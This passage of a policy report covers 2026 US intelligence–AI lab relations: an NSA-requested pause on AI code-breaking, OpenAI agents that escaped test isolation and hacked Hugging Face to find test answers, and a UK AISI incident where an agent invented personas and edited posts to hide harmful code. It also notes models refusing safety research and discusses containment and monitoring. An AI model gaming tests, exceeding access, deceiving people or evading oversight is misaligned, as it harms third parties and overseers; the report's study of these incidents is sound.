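The best account of the pauses that followed is Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources. They said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's work nearly stopped in November. OpenAI's date is less certain, though Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, also puts it in November. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information reported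 OpenAI's pause, the New York Times then reported that the NSA had requested it, and Reuters then reported that Google had paused too.

The companies have not explained what the pause covers. It evidently did not stop all publication, because Anthropic released new work on lattice cryptography on 30 November. The company may have finished that research before October, or the government may have agreed to its release.

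### A week of warnings

The 30 November papers describe an attack, found by unreleased models, that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said the method was not a practical break but had left the company "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Two days later the government urged everyone to adopt those standards faster. NSA (2026) advised the operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited quantum computers and recent discoveries by AI companies "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency told operators to list every use of public-key cryptography and to start with signatures built into hardware, which may be impossible to update later. From 1 January 2027, new purchases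 for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Apple, Amazon, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting the call.

On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office said that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The two messages were compatible but hard to act on, since neither named the weakened systems. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that he had been briefed but could not share all the details (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He advised people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

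Specialists tried to work out the rest from the NSA's technical guidance, which tells operators to find and remove several methods the government has not approved. Some of these methods protect websites and cryptocurrencies, and the guidance suggests longer RSA keys as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA had already specified a larger curve and longer RSA keys before the discoveries. Bitcoin, which depends on a 256-bit curve, lost more than 20 percent of its value.

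On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement to calm people. They confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, but they were bringing forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

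| System | What it does | What AI had found by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA and elliptic curves | Agree on keys and sign data across most of the internet | Undisclosed weaknesses, probably in one or both |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | NIST's main post-quantum standards | A theoretical attack with no practical effect |
| HAWK | Candidate signature scheme, not in use | Keys had about half their intended strength |
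| AES | Scrambles data once both sides have a key | A faster but still impractical attack on seven of 10 rounds |

### The rules under consideration

According to the Reuters report, the NSA has shared three proposals with AI companies. People in the industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first, and companies would limit customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

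Companies have already begun to adopt the third proposal. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to keep both the models they sell and those they use in-house from helping anyone find new ways to break common encryption. A clearance rule would be a bigger change, because the government often requires clearances for contractors who handle its secrets but has rarely used them to decide who may work on theoretical science.

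### What a pause could protect

Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the labs' results. A mathematical attack is an attractive target because it may fit in a short document, and a thief can use it without the model that found it. If the labs cannot keep out China's best hackers, they can only prevent the theft of a new attack by not discovering it. A pause does less to protect existing results, although the companies say they have restricted access to them.

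A pause might also give the rest of the world time to change its encryption. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) cites a NIST estimate that replacing an algorithm across the systems that use it has historically taken 10 to 20 years. Under a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, the old encryption must hold for as long as the conversion takes plus however long the data must stay private. If a hospital needs four years to convert its network and must keep its records private for 10, the records it sends just before converting need protection until 14 years from now. Anyone who recorded that traffic could read it if the old encryption were broken before then, even if the hospital had already converted.

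OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results. He called encryption a special case, so his remarks do not imply that he would accept the same control over other research.

### What a pause costs

A pause gains time only if people outside it don't make the same discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, and that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Some evidence supports her view. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months,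 the July attacks cost little more than a researcher's salary, and Anthropic has helped publish CryptanalysisBench, a set of test problems that anyone can use to measure a model's code-breaking.

One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. Some estimates put China's models only 90 days behind, but Anthropic has not lost two-thirds of its lead, because the pause applies to work on cryptography and the company can go on improving its models in general. The labs may still lose ground in cryptography, the field where the government most wants them ahead.

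A clearance rule would affect foreign staff most, since the government generally grants clearances only to US citizens. Reuters' other source said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Labs would have to seek exemptions or reserve the research for Americans, and the people they excluded could take jobs at foreign labs, where the rule would not apply.

Defenders would also lose knowledge when they need it most. Cryptographers learn which systems to trust by attacking them, and most post-quantum systems are young. SIKE, a candidate that passed several rounds of NIST's review, was broken in 2022 by an attack that took an hour on an ordinary computer. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged help from AI published an attack on McEliece, a scheme nearly 50 years old. The attack was estimated to need less computation than NIST's security threshold. If ML-KEM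 has a similar flaw, it would be much better to find out before banks and governments finish adopting it. The labs whose research is now paused have some of the best tools for checking.

Users can reduce this risk by using two systems together, as many web browsers already do. The browser agrees on one key with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then combines them, so an attacker must break both. But if Valsorda is right about the smaller curves, the security of these connections depends mostly on ML-KEM.

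### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

The NSA and outside cryptographers have had similar disputes since public-key cryptography began. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' society, that discussing cryptography at international meetings could violate the arms export rules. Martin Hellman's group from Stanford was due to speak at an IEEE conference that October. Stanford's lawyers worried about defending students in court, so Hellman presented his students' papers himself while they stood beside him. The Senate committee that examined DES found that no NSA official had prompted the letter. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to restrict publication of cryptographic research was unconstitutional.

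The government also had the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. In 1978 it issued such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and withdrew it within weeks after an outcry. In 1987 it issued one covering a method of proving identity that Adi Shamir and two colleagues had invented in Israel. It soon dropped that order, which told foreign scientists not to disclose research they had already presented at conferences. The act is little use against an AI lab, which can keep a mathematical result secret or publish it without applying for a patent.

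Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, tried persuasion instead. After he publicly called for a dialogue, a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The scheme could not stop a paper from getting out once copies were circulating. In 1989, after the NSA objected, Xerox held back a paper on fast encryption by its employee Ralph Merkle, but someone with a copy gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it online.

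Export controls lasted longer. Until the late 1990s, the government generally allowed American companies to export software only if its keys were short, often 40 bits. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers. Foreign companies could sell stronger products, and Americans got around the rules by means such as a book from MIT Press that contained the source code of PGP, a free encryption program, and could legally be taken abroad. The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short export keys, which let attackers weaken secure connections.

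Daniel Bernstein, who later studied Dual_EC_DRBG, challenged the controls in court. As a graduate student he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it online. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 by two votes to one, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the court ruled. His win therefore set no binding appeals precedent, although another federal appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

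A formal ban on publishing AI-found attacks would invite a similar lawsuit. The government might have a better chance of defending a rule about who may run certain experiments, since it could argue that the rule regulates conduct rather than speech. Congress has made nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment anyone works them out, but no comparable law covers cryptography. The labs agreed to the present pause, so there is no government order for a court to strike down.

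That agreement also explains why the NSA did better in 2026 than in 1981, when Inman had to persuade researchers at many universities. By 2026, three companies that already worked with the government controlled most of the strongest models.

### Who gets the first look

The NSA would see each discovery first, and it also breaks codes. Soghoian told Reuters that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield" making the decisions there. Foreign ministries and armies use RSA and elliptic curves too, so a weakness that American companies must urgently repair could also help the agency eavesdrop, and would be more useful the longer others did not know about it.

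The agency behaved better in December than one might expect from its history. When it learned in the 1970s that IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, it asked the company to keep quiet, and other designers remained exposed until 1990. It kept the EternalBlue flaw secret for more than five years. This time it warned the public sooner than the companies expected. It also told operators to remove methods that it does not approve for national security systems, so much of the benefit went to businesses and ordinary users.

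But the NSA had a weaker reason to stay silent than in those cases, because two labs had already found weaknesses independently and it could not count on keeping them to itself. The talks began in the summer and the warning came on 2 December. Outsiders cannot work out how long the agency knew about the weaknesses privately, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. No public evidence shows that the agency used the weaknesses against anyone.

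The government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws may not cover the labs' code-breaking results. Officials designed it mainly for flaws in products, and agreements with outside partners can keep a flaw out of it. Results that labs hand over under nondisclosure terms might be kept out in the same way. A first-look rule would be easier to trust if the lab had to give the result to NIST and CISA at the same time and could publish a warning after a fixed period. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days before publishing a flaw. The period might have to be longer here, because replacing an algorithm takes much longer than fixing a program, but a fixed date would prevent the intelligence agencies from extending it indefinitely.

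### Why the labs stopped

The pause shows that an intelligence agency can slow some research at a lab within weeks and without a new law. The pause was easier to arrange because the labs had reported the danger themselves, so the NSA did not have to convince them it was real. It also helped that the NSA's staff are professional code-breakers who could judge the results, which few other officials could do. The agency could ask rival labs to stop at roughly the same time, whereas a lab that stopped alone would lose out, and labs that agreed among themselves to stop might worry about antitrust law.

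The labs also knew from Anthropic's disputes earlier in the year what the government could do if they refused. There is no public evidence that officials threatened anyone over cryptography, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, reminded the companies on 5 December of their commitments in the White House accord.

Outsiders cannot check how complete the pause is. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the labs had complied, and a model trained to do better mathematics will probably get better at code-breaking even if nobody asks it to break a code. The request also concerned a danger in the NSA's area of expertise. When officials forced Mythos 5 off the market in June, they feared that people would use it to hack. In the autumn they feared that China would steal a way to break encryption. VandeHei gave no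 reasons for the other models he said the administration had rejected or pulled back, so these are the two cases in which the public knows roughly why the government stepped in. In both, officials were worried about what people might do with a model's abilities, rather than about a model disobeying its developer.

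## 2023 to 2026: what the agencies do about misalignment

The NSA asked labs to stop code-breaking research because officials feared what foreign spies would do with the results. In July 2026, AI agents taking tests of hacking ability broke into other people's computers while looking for ways to pass. No spy or criminal was directing them. Few of the agencies' instructions apply to such an event, and the agencies seem to have had almost no part in investigating it.

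### What the agencies' instructions cover

The NSA defines AI security as keeping systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". The definition then describes protecting them from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage", which mostly come from outsiders. The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 measures only hacking ability.

Section 5(d) of NSPM-11 comes closest to addressing misalignment. It directs agencies to prioritise research on reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI. The White House text defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Alignment researchers study both steerability and controllability, so an agency that wanted to study misalignment could cite this section as its authority.

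Nothing requires an agency to study a lab's unreleased models. The research is meant to serve the agencies' own missions, so an agency could work only on making a targeting system dependable. Most of the neighbouring paragraphs give officials 120 days to produce something, but paragraph 5(d) sets no deadline and requires no report. The memorandum also defines an AI incident as degraded performance or lost data, whether from a malfunction or an attack. That definition is a poor fit for an agent that works extremely well and uses its skill to rob a stranger.

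Under President Biden's NSM-25, the civilian AI Safety Institute was to test, among other things, whether models could carry out harmful acts on their own. NSPM-11 does not give that job to anyone.

The NSA's clearest published work on misalignment is the 2026 guide to incident response that it wrote with NIST and CISA. Its centre's public page describes no research on why agents break their limits. The agency may well do such research in secret, but secret research does little to help the labs' own alignment teams.

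ODNI released its public threat assessment in March 2026, before that summer's incidents, so the 2027 edition will be a better test of whether the intelligence community considers loss of control over an American model a threat.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know whose AI was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it.

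OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. It had reduced the models' safeguards and cut off their direct access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an experimental model that the company never intended to release. Agents running on that model reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had left connected for installing software. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to look for them.

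OpenAI had intended most of these agents to work alone. On 12 May, during training, one agent left a note in a shared file store asking the others for a missing file, and the agents gradually began using the store as a message board. METR found in an independent review that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days.

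OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so the agents that misbehaved were mostly those with no honest way to succeed. Training had also taught them to cheat. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their surroundings, and the training rewarded some of this.

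Much of the attack was unnecessary even for cheating. Most of the agents had already used public files to get the code that proves a task solved. They kept going because they had read that the graders would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking another company was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that against its goal. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, described the behaviour as score-seeking rather than a long-term scheme.

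### Who investigated

OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly and 68 days after the first note. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

OpenAI led the investigation. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what the agents did, and METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own findings. Hugging Face used its own staff and outside forensic specialists. Neither company's first disclosure mentions help from the NSA, the CIA or ODNI. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

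The rest of the government mostly sought information. The White House was monitoring the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department the following week, according to *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (Axios, 2026). The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing in a letter that House Homeland Security Democrats (2026) published. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation in August.

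The intelligence agencies were interested in the Hugging Face breach. Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026) reports that Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, called it the most consequential hack since the Morris worm, which crippled much of the early internet in 1988. But the agencies' usual methods would have helped little. The records that identified the attacker were on OpenAI's computers, which the NSA cannot search without an invitation. Between 16 and 21 July, an investigator who looked for a foreign service or a criminal gang would have been pursuing the wrong suspects.

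### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar accident the same month. It was comparing two simulated networks it uses to measure hacking ability, and it ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations.

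In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

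Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent: one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused. Some instructions also contained mistakes that made a task look impossible by permitted means. Those mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

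The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. The institute published its account on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It investigated the incident itself, with help from Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, which hosts the software project, and planned an independent review by METR. The report mentions Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, only as a source of advice for other organisations.

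In October the institute published a longer study, in which researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

### What secrecy would have cost

Other labs could use what these investigations found. OpenAI's account is a warning to any company that gives agents impossible tasks and no acceptable way to give up. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real systems during tests, and later counted four such incidents. It traced all four to tests built by the same contractor, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet although the models' instructions described a closed simulation. Another lab that had hired that contractor would want to check its own tests. If an agency had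 classified the finding, few of the people who build such tests could have read it.

Outside researchers also corrected the record. OpenAI's August timeline said an agent first recovered Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. In September, researchers who had reviewed the activity found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, according to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). The researchers could find this because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already published enough to show them what to look for.

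Poor communication inside OpenAI made the damage worse. In late May, one team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know what that meant. They rebuilt the file store, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July.

The usual counterintelligence advice is to divide knowledge into compartments, but the compartments RAND recommends for algorithmic secrets would also make a researcher who notices something odd in training less likely to mention it to the person who runs the servers. A lab could reduce this conflict by letting staff freely share reports of strange model behaviour while restricting access to the training methods, though a good report often has to describe the method.

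Some secrecy is still necessary. The agents found flaws in software that other companies use, and publishing those at once would have helped criminals. OpenAI reported the flaws privately to the software's maker and published its findings about the agents' behaviour. An agency could divide its results in the same way. Some politicians want the government to publish more. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible while working alongside the NSA. In his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he argues that open findings help the whole field. The dangers he lists are theft by adversaries and tampering by foreign states.

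### Looking for a foreign adversary

Intelligence officers are trained to ask who is behind an attack, and their legal powers depend on the answer. A FISA order, for example, must target a foreign power or its agent, and an American company's software acting by accident is neither. Criminal investigators would also struggle, because federal hacking law generally requires intent to break in, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended that.

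The government's system for testing new models has a similar gap. Executive Order 14409 offers agencies access to a model before it goes to outside partners, on the assumption that the danger begins when other people can use it. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never due for release, so the agencies would probably have seen it only if OpenAI had asked about it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 because its abilities resembled those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. Weeks after that delay, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some of Hugging Face's private data. The officials had reason to worry about the model's abilities, but testing those abilities could not have shown whether it would use them without permission.

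A focus on foreign rivals can also make misalignment harder to fix, because a lab that fears China is close behind feels it has less time. On 28 July, staff at the leading labs published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately slow AI development. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive. Nolan notes the long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage. Some experts she cites favour an agreement like those on nuclear arms, in which each side could check the other's compliance.

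NSPM-11, by contrast, has the stated aim of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". It orders intelligence on foreign AI but no estimate of how likely American models are to escape their developers' control. A president who receives regular intelligence on Chinese progress but nothing comparable on misalignment will hear more reasons to speed up AI development than to slow it down.

The focus on foreign rivals also fits the Hugging Face case poorly because a Chinese model helped the company analyse an attack by an American one. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because a log full of attack commands looks much like an attack. It then used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. Z.ai was one of the six companies accused of distillation in the September advisory.

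The agencies still have reason to care about misalignment. Former officials and security experts quoted in Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) warned that old systems, contractors and the government's own use of AI could let an AI agent into federal networks by accident. One of Anthropic's models had already filed incomplete visa applications with the State Department by mistake. The NSA director is responsible for the security of national security systems whoever attacks them, so he would have to deal with an AI agent inside one even if no foreigner had sent it.

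### Where the agencies could still help

A lab might tell an intelligence agency things that it would not publish. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI's disclosure led to a state investigation and a letter from a coalition of states, which gives companies a reason to keep their next incident quiet. The labs did report their code-breaking results to the NSA privately, and the agency got them to act. But labs can also confide in outside researchers. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate and allowed them to publish, and neither has contracts to award or court cases to bring. A private channel to the government would also not have helped in May or June, because the people who could have used it did not yet understand what they were seeing.

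Security measures offer a better argument, because many of the measures that prevent theft also contain AI agents. After the incident, OpenAI isolated its tests more strictly and tightened its rules on internet access and its controls on model weights. Anthropic blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. The NSA knows a great deal about isolating computers and could review such designs.

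The two purposes still require different settings. A cap of 1 megabit a second on outgoing data would slow the theft of a model's weights to months, but it would still let out nearly 11 gigabytes a day. Commands, passwords and messages are so small that an agent could run an entire break-in under that cap. To stop the break-in, a lab has to control where traffic goes as well as how much there is. It also has to assume that the model will look for flaws in any remaining connection, as OpenAI's agents did.

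The agencies' experience with disloyal employees partly applies to misaligned models. OpenAI finally noticed its agents through their unusual use of credentials, a standard sign of an insider. It has since added an alarm that must reach staff within 30 minutes and pauses the model if nobody resolves it in that time. Labs have an advantage over counterintelligence officers because they can read much of a model's written reasoning, though the reasoning may leave out things that matter.

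Other insider controls assume that people act independently. Two-person approval works because a thief needs an accomplice, but two agents running on the same model may share a fault. At Hugging Face, one agent hesitated over running unauthorised code, and another posted a go-ahead on the message board with a six-minute deadline. A lab that let one agent approve another's work would get much less protection than it does from two employees. An agency adviser who had only dealt with people might miss this.

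The code-breaking pause shows that an agency can get rival labs to stop work at about the same time. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. Some in the industry credited the employees' statement for these pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that they were a good first step but that the industry needed slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify. An agency might be able to organise such slowdowns, but it would then need to decide when training could safely restart. The NSA can make that decision for code-breaking, because it can judge whether the world has replaced its old encryption, but it has shown no public expertise in judging whether a retrained model has stopped cheating or has only become better at hiding it.

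### Britain's institute

The example of UK AISI suggests that a government body can have close ties to intelligence agencies and still work on misalignment. The institute is part of the science ministry, but its director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ. It has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI and on how researchers should report weaknesses in AI safeguards. Like the NSA, it tests the hacking ability of AI models.

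UK AISI also studies misalignment and publishes its findings. *Updates on AISI's work* lists dozens of studies, including attempts to defeat the systems AI companies use to monitor their own models. In July 2026, before its own accident, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. In September it found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It runs the Alignment Project, a fund that had reached £27 million by February 2026 and was paying for 60 outside research projects.

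In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research. The team published its methods, so other researchers can repeat the test on newer models and debate whether open refusals are a concern.

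Anthropic had given the institute that early version before release, knowing that the institute publishes its results. This weakens the claim that labs will be candid with a government only if it keeps their secrets. The institute withholds a narrower set of information, such as working attacks that someone could copy.

The British arrangement has advantages that the United States would find hard to copy. Britain's institute is much better funded than CAISI and does not buy AI for spying or war, so labs have less reason to fear losing a contract over a bad result. But it relies on foreign companies for access to their models and cannot stop a release. Its July accident happened partly because it kept allowing internet access by default as models became more capable, and it had no system designed to monitor tests as they ran. It published those mistakes along with the findings. An American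 agency that made the same mistakes in a classified test might have had good reasons to say nothing, leaving other testers to discover the problem themselves.

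## 2013 to 2026: what association with surveillance agencies costs

A lab that works with an intelligence agency risks its reputation. Users may suspect that the lab hands over their conversations, staff may refuse to do the work, and foreign customers may buy elsewhere. Groups that campaign for AI safety run a similar risk, because people who distrust the agencies may see warnings about AI as an excuse to give the agencies more power.

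The closest thing to a test of these harms began in June 2013, when newspapers started publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. They showed that the NSA was collecting millions of Americans' phone records. Under a programme called PRISM, the agency was also using Section 702 to obtain foreigners' messages from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Facebook. The companies denied giving the government direct access to their servers, but secrecy rules kept them from saying much about what they did provide.

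### Opinion at home

Americans turned against the NSA's programmes gradually. In a Pew poll of July 2013, 50 percent approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data and 44 percent disapproved. By January 2014, 40 percent approved and 53 percent disapproved. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015.

Public opinion of the NSA is now evenly split. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), a February survey of 1,063 adults, 29 percent called the agency trustworthy, 29 percent called it untrustworthy, and the rest took neither side. The FBI was rated trustworthy by 33 percent and untrustworthy by 35 percent, compared with 26 and 37 percent for the CIA and 52 and 12 percent for NASA. The NSA is not widely hated, but a lab doesn't gain much public trust by working with it.

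People are warier when the question is about their own data. In YouGov's June survey, *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), 62 percent thought technology companies had a greater duty to protect customers' privacy than to help the government fight terrorism and crime, and 20 percent thought the reverse. A quarter had at some time decided not to post or send something because the government might be monitoring it. Such self-censorship would hurt a chatbot company, because users often tell chatbots things they would not post in public.

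Yet much of the public also wants the government to check AI. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, found that 59 percent favoured government tests for national security risks, 23 percent opposed them, and 70 percent would require labs to protect their systems against foreign governments. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), from another advocacy group, 81 percent of Republican voters would let the government delay a system that national security experts judged a serious cyber or biological threat. The question assumed that the experts had found a real danger, which probably raised the figure.

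People who can choose who oversees AI tend to prefer someone other than the NSA, although neither of the two poll questions described here named the agency. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies ranked highest. In a Fox News poll, voters split between the industry, the states and Congress, and only 11 percent chose the president, to whom the intelligence agencies answer.

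Safety advocates' choice of ally may also affect which party listens to them. YouGov found that half of Democrats but only 8 percent of Republicans rated the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, as untrustworthy. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. An advocate who presents AI safety as a job for the NSA might therefore win some Republicans and lose some Democrats, though no poll seems to have measured this directly. There is strong evidence that Americans dislike surveillance, but only weak evidence that they would blame a lab or a campaign group for accepting the agencies' help against spies.

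### What users did

OpenAI gave its users an early reason to worry in June 2024, when it appointed Paul Nakasone, who had led the NSA until that February, to its board and its safety and security committee (OpenAI, 2024). He would help protect the company from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*. In response, Snowden told people never to trust OpenAI or its products (Roytburg, 2024).

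Nakasone knew better than almost anyone how foreign services break into networks. He had publicly defended Section 702, which could be used to collect messages from a chatbot company's foreign users, though a board seat gave him no authority to pass those messages on. There is no sign that the appointment drove users away. That August, OpenAI said that 200 million people used ChatGPT each week, twice as many as the previous November.

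OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic, provoked a bigger reaction. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app about four times as often as the day before, and one-star reviews rose almost ninefold, according to figures from the app tracker Sensor Tower (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart.

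The number of people using ChatGPT changed little. Its daily American users fell 13 percent that Saturday, but they were only 2 percent below the previous week's level, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Boycott organisers announced a figure of more than 2.5 million, but The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* traces it to a mix of website pledges, social media shares and app data, so it is not a count of people who left. ITIF (2026) found on 25 February that 56 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about Anthropic's dispute.

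Under public pressure, OpenAI nevertheless changed the deal within days, distancing itself somewhat from the NSA. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the new terms bar intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers, and the department affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. By the autumn, OpenAI was reporting code-breaking results to the NSA. The March terms do not prevent this, because they cover only the use of OpenAI's services.

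### Staff

Google staff won the best-known protest of this kind, over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google had joined the programme in September 2017, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, one of the 18 intelligence agencies, later took over much of it. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google executives played the work down as a $9 million contract while the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

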